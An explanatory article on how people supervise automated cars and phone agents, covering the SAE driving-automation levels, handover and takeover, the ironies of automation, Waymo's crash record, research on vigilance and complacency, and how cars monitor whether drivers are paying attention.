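# Human supervision and handover in automated cars and phones

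## Which tasks automation leaves to the person

Cars that steer themselves and phones that operate their own apps do a large part of a task and leave the rest to a person, who may have to watch the road, respond to an alarm, approve a payment or advise a stopped vehicle from an office. All of these jobs are supervision, which means watching, approving or standing ready to correct a system that is doing the task. They differ a good deal in difficulty but are easy to confuse, because someone supervising a machine mostly appears to be doing nothing.

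The Chinese car brand Stelato has begun testing a system that drives on motorways between cities at up to 120 km/h, according to Rinnovabili's *Auto a guida autonoma*. It changes lanes, slows down near exits and apparently works in darkness, snow and moderate rain. While it drives, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road and do something else. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the person must resume control. Under a Chinese standard that takes effect in July 2027, a car must pull over and stop by itself if its driver does not respond within ten seconds.

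A phone agent is software that carries out a multi-step task by operating the phone's apps, as Google's Gemini screen automation does. When asked to order the week's groceries, it opens the shop's app, searches for each item, fills the cart and stops at the payment page. The owner then reviews the cart and decides whether to approve the order. If the owner takes an hour to respond, the worst likely outcome is a lost delivery slot.

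### What the SAE levels say about the driver

For cars, the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, a professional body of engineers, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (driving wherever a human could). SAE International published J3016, the document that defines these levels, in 2014 and revised it in April 2021 and September 2026. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026).

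The new edition has new one-line descriptions of the levels, which SAE International warns are not the definitions. At Level 2, the system supports the driver in both steering and speed, while the driver supervises continually and intervenes when necessary. At Level 3, the system drives under defined conditions, and a human has to drive "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". At Level 4, the system also drives under defined conditions, but mitigating risk does not require a human to drive. A car buyer could learn very little about their own role from the 2021 labels for these levels, which were "partial", "conditional" and "high" driving automation.

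SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition that has since been replaced, defines the driving task as everything required in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying what is around the car, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, with only limited detection of objects and events. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task while it is engaged.

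An automated driving system drives only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. One system's domain might be slow traffic on motorways in fair weather with good lane markings. The edge of a domain is not always sharp. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 car that needs visible lane lines continues through a short stretch without them by using a digital map or the vehicle ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system issues a takeover request.

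The fallback is what happens at that edge or after a failure. Either a person resumes driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 2, the driver performs the fallback. At Level 3, this falls to the fallback user, the person who must respond to a takeover request. If the car has met a crash scene, that person may steer around it without stopping. A Level 4 car must perform the fallback itself. In SAE International's example, a driverless city car with a fault turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

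A Level 3 car may also be able to park itself sometimes, for example on an empty shoulder. In 2021, SAE International still classed such a car as Level 3 because the system could not guarantee a safe stop in every case. China's new standard makes the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 less clear. As Rinnovabili points out, a car that must change lanes, pull over and stop whenever its driver fails to respond needs backup hardware and decision-making close to Level 4. In theory, an unresponsive driver would then be more of a nuisance than a danger, but a rule cannot guarantee that the manoeuvre would work on a crowded motorway at 120 km/h.

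In this scheme, a level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A level also applies to a feature while it is in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of a trip and Level 3 on the next.

People also assume that a higher level is better. SAE International says the levels are names, not ranks, but *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) notes that people still refer to them as ranks. It cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no Level 3 car had reached the European market. The German road research institute BASt has proposed three modes for the public instead: assisted, automated and autonomous. These match the person's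 duties more closely than the six levels do, but they cover only people inside the car.

### Four roles

Sorting the jobs by what makes the person act gives four roles, which cut across cars and phones.

| Role | In cars | On phones | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching constantly | Level 2 | Autocorrect; an agent whose user follows every step | The error takes effect |
| Standing by | Level 3 | Rare | The car may have to stop where it is |
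| Approving at set points | Some lane changes at Level 2 | Autofill; an agent that stops before payment | The task waits |
| Answering calls for help | Level 4, through remote staff | An agent stuck at a login page; a routine that reports a failure | The car stays stopped, or the task stays unfinished |

A person who has to watch an automated system constantly also has to find its errors. For example, adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the vehicle in front, may let the gap shrink in a curve without sounding an alarm, so the driver has to notice and brake. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on NewlyPossible.org, states the rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". This is true even with hands off the wheel, although Kim and colleagues note that users may find it hard to tell a hands-free Level 2 car that starts its own lane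 changes from a Level 3 car. Autocorrect requires the same kind of attention, though with far lower stakes, because users have to read a replacement to find out whether it is wrong.

Most users of automated cars also have this role. In China, Level 2 systems have reached 70.5% of passenger vehicles, according to a ministry figure in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. In Europe, Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first carmakers to win approval for Level 3, but both have paused its development, citing cost and limited demand, as the Greek business site newmoney reports in *Η κούρσα για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση στρέφεται στα συστήματα Επιπέδου 2*. Level 2 offers customers many of the same comforts for a fraction of the price, and legal responsibility stays with the driver. For now, then, carmakers have a stronger commercial incentive to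 develop cars that do more of the driving but still need a person to watch all of it.

Standing by requires what SAE International calls receptivity. Its 2021 text gives the example of a fire alarm, which a person can become aware of without having monitored it. A Level 3 fallback user may likewise ignore the road but must respond to a takeover request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. The user must also respond to some failures whether or not a request comes, such as a burst front tyre that pulls the car hard to the left, but is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

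Few phone tasks require a person to stand by, because most can pause without harm. One that comes close is having an agent buy concert tickets while a reservation timer runs down.

Some automated systems pause at set points for the user to approve or reject what the system has done or is about to do, a step called confirmation. On a phone, this can be the user's only task. Autofill works this way on a small scale, offering an address that the user accepts with a tap. In cars, some Level 2 systems propose a lane change and wait for the driver's consent, but the driver also has to watch the road throughout. The user roles that SAE International listed in 2021 were driver, passenger, fallback user, dispatcher and remote assistant, with no separate role for approving at set points.

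One task left to people is answering calls for help, usually while they are busy with something else and often from another building. In cars this is called remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a driverless car while the car does the driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that has stopped for a large object in its lane. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The role is becoming an occupation with its own training. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, published guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants. The guidance also covers the design of their screens and the assistants' well-being (AVSC 2026).

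A remote person who steers and brakes is driving. The 2021 edition of J3016 allows a fallback user to be outside the vehicle, so a car with nobody inside may still be a Level 3 car if its safety depends on a remote person taking the controls in time. Whether remote staff are standing by as a fallback or answering calls for help depends on what happens if nobody responds. A Level 4 car must reach a safe stop without its remote staff, who are there to help it resume the trip.

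Ordinary phone routines fit the levels of driving automation less well than cars do. A routine that silences the phone every night resembles Level 4 because it runs unsupervised, but nobody has certified that it will fail safely. It may also fail without alerting its owner, who then may not know to step in.

### Supervisory control and the four stages

The idea behind all four roles is older than automated cars. In 1978, the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described supervisory control in a report on undersea robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Under supervisory control, a computer handles sensing and movement from moment to moment, while a person sets its goals, observes the results and steps in from time to time. The grocery shopper is a supervisor in this sense, and so is the driver of a Level 2 car, although the driver has much less time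 to step in.

Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-step scale, running from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without regard to the person. Two neighbouring steps in the middle matter for phones. On the first, the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves, while on the next it carries the action out unless the person objects within a limited time. If a shopper doesn't respond, the phone buys nothing under the first rule but completes the purchase under the second. Researchers have tried to adapt the scale to driving, partly because it can include forms of cooperation that the SAE levels leave out, but Kim and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found it causes confusions of its own.

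A single scale of automation doesn't show which part of the work the machine is doing. To address this, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000): gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

In the motorway car, the system performs all four stages while it is engaged. Its sensors detect the vehicles around it, its software estimates where they are heading and selects a speed and a lane, and the system steers and brakes. At a takeover request, all four stages pass to the person at once, and the person has to complete them roughly in order. Someone who has been reading must look up, work out which of the surrounding vehicles matters, choose between braking and changing lane, and then act. Their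 hands can be back on the wheel well before they complete the first two stages, so grabbing the wheel quickly is weak evidence that they are ready to drive.

The phone agent gathers information by reading the shop's screens. It analyses what it finds, for instance by matching "oat milk" against a dozen products, then decides on a brand and quantity, and acts by tapping. It hands only one decision back to the shopper, which is whether to approve the order at the payment page. This is a much lighter load than the driver's, but the shopper's approval depends on gathering and analysis they took no part in. They see the carton in the cart but not the eleven products the agent passed over, so they can easily spot a wrong quantity but not a poor choice among similar products.

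### Handover, takeover and handback

A handover is any transfer of control between a person and an automated system. It is called a takeover when the person resumes control and a handback when the person returns control to the system. Passing the whole task back and forth is called traded control. In shared control, the person and the machine both steer at the same time.

A driver who steers the motorway car around a crash scene performs a takeover. Once the road ahead is back within the operational design domain, the driver can re-engage the system, which is the handback. The phone agent may need the owner to type a password, which is a brief takeover followed immediately by a handback. If the owner approves the order and the agent makes the final tap, the approval is neither a takeover nor a handback, because the owner has allowed the action without performing it. If the owner presses the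 payment button instead, that step is a takeover, even though the two screens may look almost identical.

Handbacks get less attention than takeovers, perhaps because no alarm goes with them, but they can also go wrong. A driver may press the button, feel the car hold its lane and start reading a book, without realizing that only the Level 2 feature has engaged, which steers the car but requires the driver to watch the road. Researchers call this mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what the automation is currently doing or responsible for.

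## Why automated systems still need a person

Supervising a machine takes time and is often dull, so designers would presumably remove the supervisor if they could. They keep one because some situations fall outside their plans, because only users know what they want and will permit, because small errors add up over a long task, and because test driving alone cannot prove that a car is safe without a driver. These reasons matter to different degrees in cars and phones, and driverless taxis have already got around some of them.

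### Situations the designers did not foresee

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had both stop arms out, so the taxi had to wait. The taxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the taxi drove past, according to preliminary findings by US accident investigators reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

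Designers of automated taxis for American streets will think of school buses, but they can't list every way in which a bus, its lights and the surrounding traffic might appear to the sensors, so software that handles the tested cases may still fail on a new one. Waymo issued a software recall over school buses in December 2025. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator wants to know whether the recall worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for fully deploying the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

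A person can apply general knowledge to a scene that the software handles badly. Having someone on call makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one. The Austin assistant presumably knew what a school bus was and still gave the wrong answer. A person on call also helps only if the system detects that it needs help. If a shop redesigns its checkout page overnight, a phone agent may tap the wrong button and carry on, and only someone who is watching, or who checks the order later, will catch the error.

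### Goals and permissions that only the user can supply

Even a system that never made a mistake would need a person to tell it what to do. A car needs very little instruction. Once the passenger chooses a destination, the road layout and traffic law determine most of the rest, so the car can drive for an hour without further instructions. An agent ordering groceries needs much more. If the oat milk is sold out, the shopper may want soya milk, a different shop or nothing at all. The agent can guess from past orders, but the shopper may not have formed a preference until the question comes up.

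Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, had eight people try existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip and filling a cart with pizza ingredients. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. One said the outcome was far from what they had intended, and that they could have clarified their instructions if the agent had stopped earlier. The sample was small and the agents also made plain mistakes, but even an agent that reads screens perfectly can misunderstand a vague request.

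A more capable agent will need to ask its owner fewer clarifying questions about an order, but it will still need the owner's permission to pay for it. Some of the agents that Zhou and colleagues examined paused when they had no payment details or login. Storing a card number on the phone would supply the payment details, but the owner would still have to authorise the spending, either by approving each order or by setting a limit in advance. Someone must also be legally responsible for the purchase.

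### Errors that accumulate over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If errors occur independently, the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A ten-step task at 90% per step succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a hundred-step task at 99% per step succeeds 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a task ten times as long with roughly the same chance of success.

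| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Zhou and colleagues write that agent tasks often take about 30 steps. They also cite a 30% success rate on ten-step tasks, which would correspond to about 89% per step. That rate comes from older models and is weak evidence about current ones, but the compounding of errors across steps still matters because people can respond to a better agent by giving it longer tasks.

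The formula is too pessimistic in some respects. An agent that puts the wrong item in a cart may notice and remove it. Errors can also cluster. An agent that misreads a shop's layout may fail at many steps of one order and none of the next, so more orders succeed than the formula predicts. In driving, constant feedback keeps many errors from building up. A car that drifts a few centimetres towards the lane line can steer back after its next measurement, so the thousands of small corrections it makes on a trip don't each need to be perfect.

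A person who checks the work partway through can stop an error from spoiling everything after it. In the hundred-step task, where the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, suppose that errors are found only at checks, and that the agent then repeats every step since the previous check. With a single check at the end, the agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. With a check after every ten steps, it needs about 111 steps. However, the person has to check about eleven times instead of about three, and the calculation assumes that they catch every error.

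### Safety that test driving cannot demonstrate

The same multiplication, applied to miles instead of steps, limits what a carmaker can learn from test driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

Suppose that a car causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ when *r* is small. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the test must be long enough that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death. Setting e⁻ʳⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

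*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is below this limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

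More common events take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show a lower rate. Test driving before a car goes on sale can therefore reveal much about ordinary crashes but very little about deaths. A phone agent is easier to test. About 30,000 orders without a wrong payment would show that it makes fewer than one in 10,000 orders, provided the test orders resemble those that real users will place.

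Carmakers can't wait 12 years, and would probably change the software many times in that period anyway. Developers usually put a trained driver in each test car instead. This makes the test safer but complicates the results, because after each intervention engineers have to work out what the car would have done on its own. UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to support their safety case with simulation and track tests as well as road trials, submit to audits of how they manage safety, and monitor their cars after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

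Doubt about a car's safety is a good reason to keep a person in it only if that person makes it safer.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why the person supervising an automated system may not be much help. It mainly covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to automate the operator's work, but leave behind whatever tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, typically checking that the machine is working and taking over when it isn't.

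Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the machine may perform like a beginner, and may also be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

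The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this. An alarm usually means something has gone wrong, so the job then requires more skill than usual from a person who has had less practice.

Owners install an automated system because they expect it to do a job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether it is doing that job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Checking is also hard because people lose attention when little happens.

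A Level 3 driver could face all of this on the motorway, after hundreds of uneventful hours and with perhaps ten seconds to respond. Future drivers may be worse off. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Someone who learns to drive in a car that does most of the driving would be in the same position as those later operators. Losing skills matters less with phones, though a shopper who has let an agent buy the groceries for years may no longer notice when a price has doubled.

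She recommended regular periods of manual control or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice on the job. Airlines can require this training of their pilots, but car owners seem unlikely to book simulator sessions.

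Bainbridge also described when to do without the operator. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response must handle it, and if no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A Level 4 car that brings itself to a safe stop fits this advice quite well. Her argument therefore supports giving people work they have enough time and practice to do, and automating the response where they don't. It gives little support to keeping a person as an emergency backup.

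*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and automation succeed partly because people adapt them to circumstances. Engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate. The benefits of adaptation are a reason to keep people somewhere in the system, though not necessarily as drivers.

### Driverless cars and their crash record

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody supervising in the car. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, its taxis have 95% fewer crashes that cause a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that cause any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deploys in any of the vehicles.

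Waymo produces this comparison itself, using crash reports it must file with NHTSA. Its researchers published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. The human baseline comes from police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one third of injury crashes not reported to police.

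The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an independent research body funded by American insurers. To address the reporting problem, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each driverless-car incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The answer was yes or possibly for only 22% of the 736 incidents in their final sample. They then compared the Waymo incidents in this group, counting only driverless trips, with human drivers' police-reported crashes.

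| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Treatment of unreported crashes | Adds an estimate to human injury crashes | Removes minor Waymo incidents |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

Agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that the reduction is real. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all severities that people would normally report. The size of the benefit in any one city is less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS baseline is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Most of it probably comes from the extra weight Waymo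 gives to certain districts and from differences in the area covered. On the IIHS figures, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was still about 76% lower than human drivers'. In Austin, its overall crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but this was based on only two Waymo crashes.

Injuries have fallen partly because many Waymo cars are empty. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also says that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, have fallen by a similar amount.

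It also matters which human drivers automated cars are compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not by itself make a car "safe". A group at Hunter College in New York argued in July 2026 that robotaxis should be compared with the taxi and ride-hailing drivers they would replace, and reported that Waymo did worse on severe crashes. According to an editor's note on *are waymo robotaxis actually safer than nyc uber and taxi drivers* (Nessen, 2026), the researchers later retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The comparison is still reasonable, but Waymo says there are no public data for making it properly.

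Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so one or two more or fewer could change the comparison. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Its total is nearly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they assumed no deaths and used a national average that includes freeways, so reaching their figure would not prove a lower death rate. Waymo also built up these miles in public service, long after it had to decide whether its cars were safe enough to release.

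A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. The taxi that passed the school bus in Austin added nothing to Waymo's crash count. Waymo's results do not apply to other companies, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that no other operator publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

Removing the driver has moved much of the human work elsewhere. Passengers still choose the destination, engineers decide where and in what weather the cars may operate, and remote assistants advise cars that are unsure what to do. When a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica struck and slightly injured a child who had run into the road, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Regulators decide whether a software fix has worked, and researchers read crash reports one by one. Teoh and colleagues say that researchers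 can't keep reading the reports by hand as the fleets grow, and want companies to report crashes and mileage in a standard form.

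## Why people miss failures, and how cars check that drivers are watching

Passengers in a Waymo taxi can ignore the road, but the driver of a Level 2 car has to catch the system's mistakes, sometimes without any warning. People who watch machines miss failures for at least three reasons: their attention fades, they check a reliable system less often, and they lose track of a situation they aren't controlling. Driver monitoring, the sensors and rules a car uses to assess whether its driver is attentive, addresses some of these problems better than others.

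### Attention declines over time

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test for this and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Their performance changed little after that.

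*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) found a similar decline in a driving simulator. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. Participants also rated the work as demanding and stressful, so boredom is probably not the whole explanation, because it takes effort to keep paying attention to something that rarely needs it.

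Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up study of 60 licensed drivers. The researchers told them that they would not need the wheel or pedals but should watch for dangerous vehicles, such as one stopped badly at a junction or intruding into their lane. Their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes, Electronics360 reported.

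People are in no physical danger in a simulator, so they may be less careful there than on a motorway. On the other hand, an experiment has to include enough hazards to measure, while a real driver may go weeks without seeing the car make a serious mistake.

### Reliable automation reduces checking

Someone who is wide awake can still miss a failure because they are looking at something else. Researchers call it complacency when a person checks an automated system less often than its failures warrant.

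In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how often people catch faults that an automated system misses. Volunteers at a computer kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand, while the system watched a set of gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes it missed one, and the volunteer had to catch it. Volunteers caught about a third of these misses when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low.

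In a second experiment, the volunteers had no task except monitoring the gauges, and they caught nearly all of the misses. This is mildly encouraging for Level 2 driving, where the driver's only official task is to watch, but using a phone adds a competing task.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research and found complacency in both experts and beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not overcome it, so carmakers may not be able to rely on drivers getting better at supervising with experience.

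Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. A person with several things to watch should look most often at those most likely to go wrong, and will inevitably miss some failures elsewhere. This seems right to me about blame, but it makes the engineering problem worse, because a driver could divide their attention sensibly and still hit a stationary car.

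### A passive observer loses track of the situation

Drivers may also be unprepared even when they are looking at the road. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had volunteers make decisions in a car navigation task, with varying amounts of help from a computer that later failed. Once it failed, volunteers who had left the whole decision to the computer took longer to decide than those who had worked without its help. They had perceived the information on the screen about as well, but understood it less.

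Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Don Norman applied the lessons of aircraft autopilots to cars in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016). They expected the most trouble from cars that do much but not all of the driving, because drivers have less and less to do but must still step in, often at short notice. Airline pilots at cruising altitude usually have some time to work out a problem, while drivers may have a second or two. Casner and colleagues wanted cars to give better feedback so that drivers could follow what the automation was doing before it failed.

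In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a self-driving car on a test track. The car drove almost faultlessly for about 30 minutes, then failed to respond to an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, but those who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A camera that checks only gaze direction would have classified all 21 as attentive.

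### Rare failures and false alarms

An obvious remedy is an alarm that sounds when the automation fails. Suppose that a system fails once in 10,000 minutes of driving, and that an alarm catches 99% of these failures but also sounds falsely in 0.1% of the minutes when nothing is wrong. The probability that any given alarm is real is:

P(failure | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

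In 10,000 minutes (167 hours) of driving, the driver hears about ten false alarms and one real one, so only about 9% of alarms are real, even though the alarm seems very accurate. Someone who drives for an hour a day would hear an alarm roughly every two weeks and have a real failure every five or six months. After several false alarms in a row, the driver has some reason to look for the problem first and brake later.

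Half of the alarms would be real if the false-alarm rate fell to a tenth of this, about one in 10,000 minutes. Designers can often achieve this by making the alarm require stronger evidence, but it will then miss more failures. If a million people each drive for an hour a day, their cars will fail 6,000 times a day, and an alarm that catches 99% of failures will miss 60, which the drivers will have to notice themselves.

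Ford made a choice of this kind in the adaptive cruise control of its electric Mustang Mach-E. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that above 65 mph the cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never seen moving. Ford was concerned that the car might otherwise mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle and brake hard in traffic. The car has a separate emergency braking system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cut-off. A driver could therefore watch the cruise control slow behind moving traffic for months and never learn that above 65 mph it would not slow for a stopped car.

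### Tempe and Mountain View

Two fatal crashes in March 2018 brought these problems to public attention. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car was a prototype driverless vehicle, but the trained operator in the driver's seat had much the same job as a Level 2 driver.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

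The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up roughly a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. The company had cut its crews from two people to one and seldom reviewed video from the camera inside the car.

Five days later in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, steered out of its lane and into the paved wedge between a motorway and an exit. It accelerated because there was no longer a car ahead, and hit the damaged crash cushion of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver did not brake or steer away, and he died. He had been playing a game on his phone, according to the NTSB's 2026 report. He had told people that Autopilot had steered towards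 the same barrier on earlier trips, so he knew about the fault but was not watching for it when it recurred.

In both crashes, the automation made a mistake that an attentive person could probably have corrected, but the person supervising it was distracted by a phone. The operator in Tempe was a paid professional, so it is hard to blame the problem on careless car owners. In the Mountain View crash, Tesla's Autopilot monitored the driver by measuring force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB concluded was a poor way to tell whether someone was paying attention.

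### How a car checks its driver

The older method uses a sensor to measure torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If the sensor detects none for a set time (15 seconds in the Mach-E's hands-on mode), the car displays a reminder. The sensor is cheap, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and some people have gotten around such sensors by attaching a weight to the wheel.

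A camera gives more direct evidence of attention. In the Mach-E, it sits on the steering column and faces the driver. Software uses the position of the driver's head and eyes to assign each glance to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or a side window. Only glances at the windscreen count as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. The warnings become more insistent and add vibration, and if the driver still doesn't look back at the windscreen, the car brakes to about 10 km/h or to a stop.

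UN Regulation No. 171 sets limits on this sequence for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. Its original text, from 2024, requires cars to monitor both hands and eyes. The driver counts as visually disengaged when looking away from every area relevant to driving, and the dashboard does not count as relevant. These are the latest times at which each step may begin at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from the moment the driver disengages:

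| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Instruction to take direct control | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| Car starts to stop itself | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

A manufacturer may act sooner or skip steps. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in the five seconds before the first request to look up, and about 650 metres in 18 seconds. The sequence can therefore deal with a driver who has fallen asleep on a clear road, but it is much too slow to prevent a crash with a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead.

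When the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. On a motorway, a car that can propose or start its own lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane if it can do so safely. After prolonged inattention, the car must lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip, at the latest when it has started this stopping procedure twice. Drivers like the system, so the prospect of losing it gives them a reason to respond to the earlier warnings.

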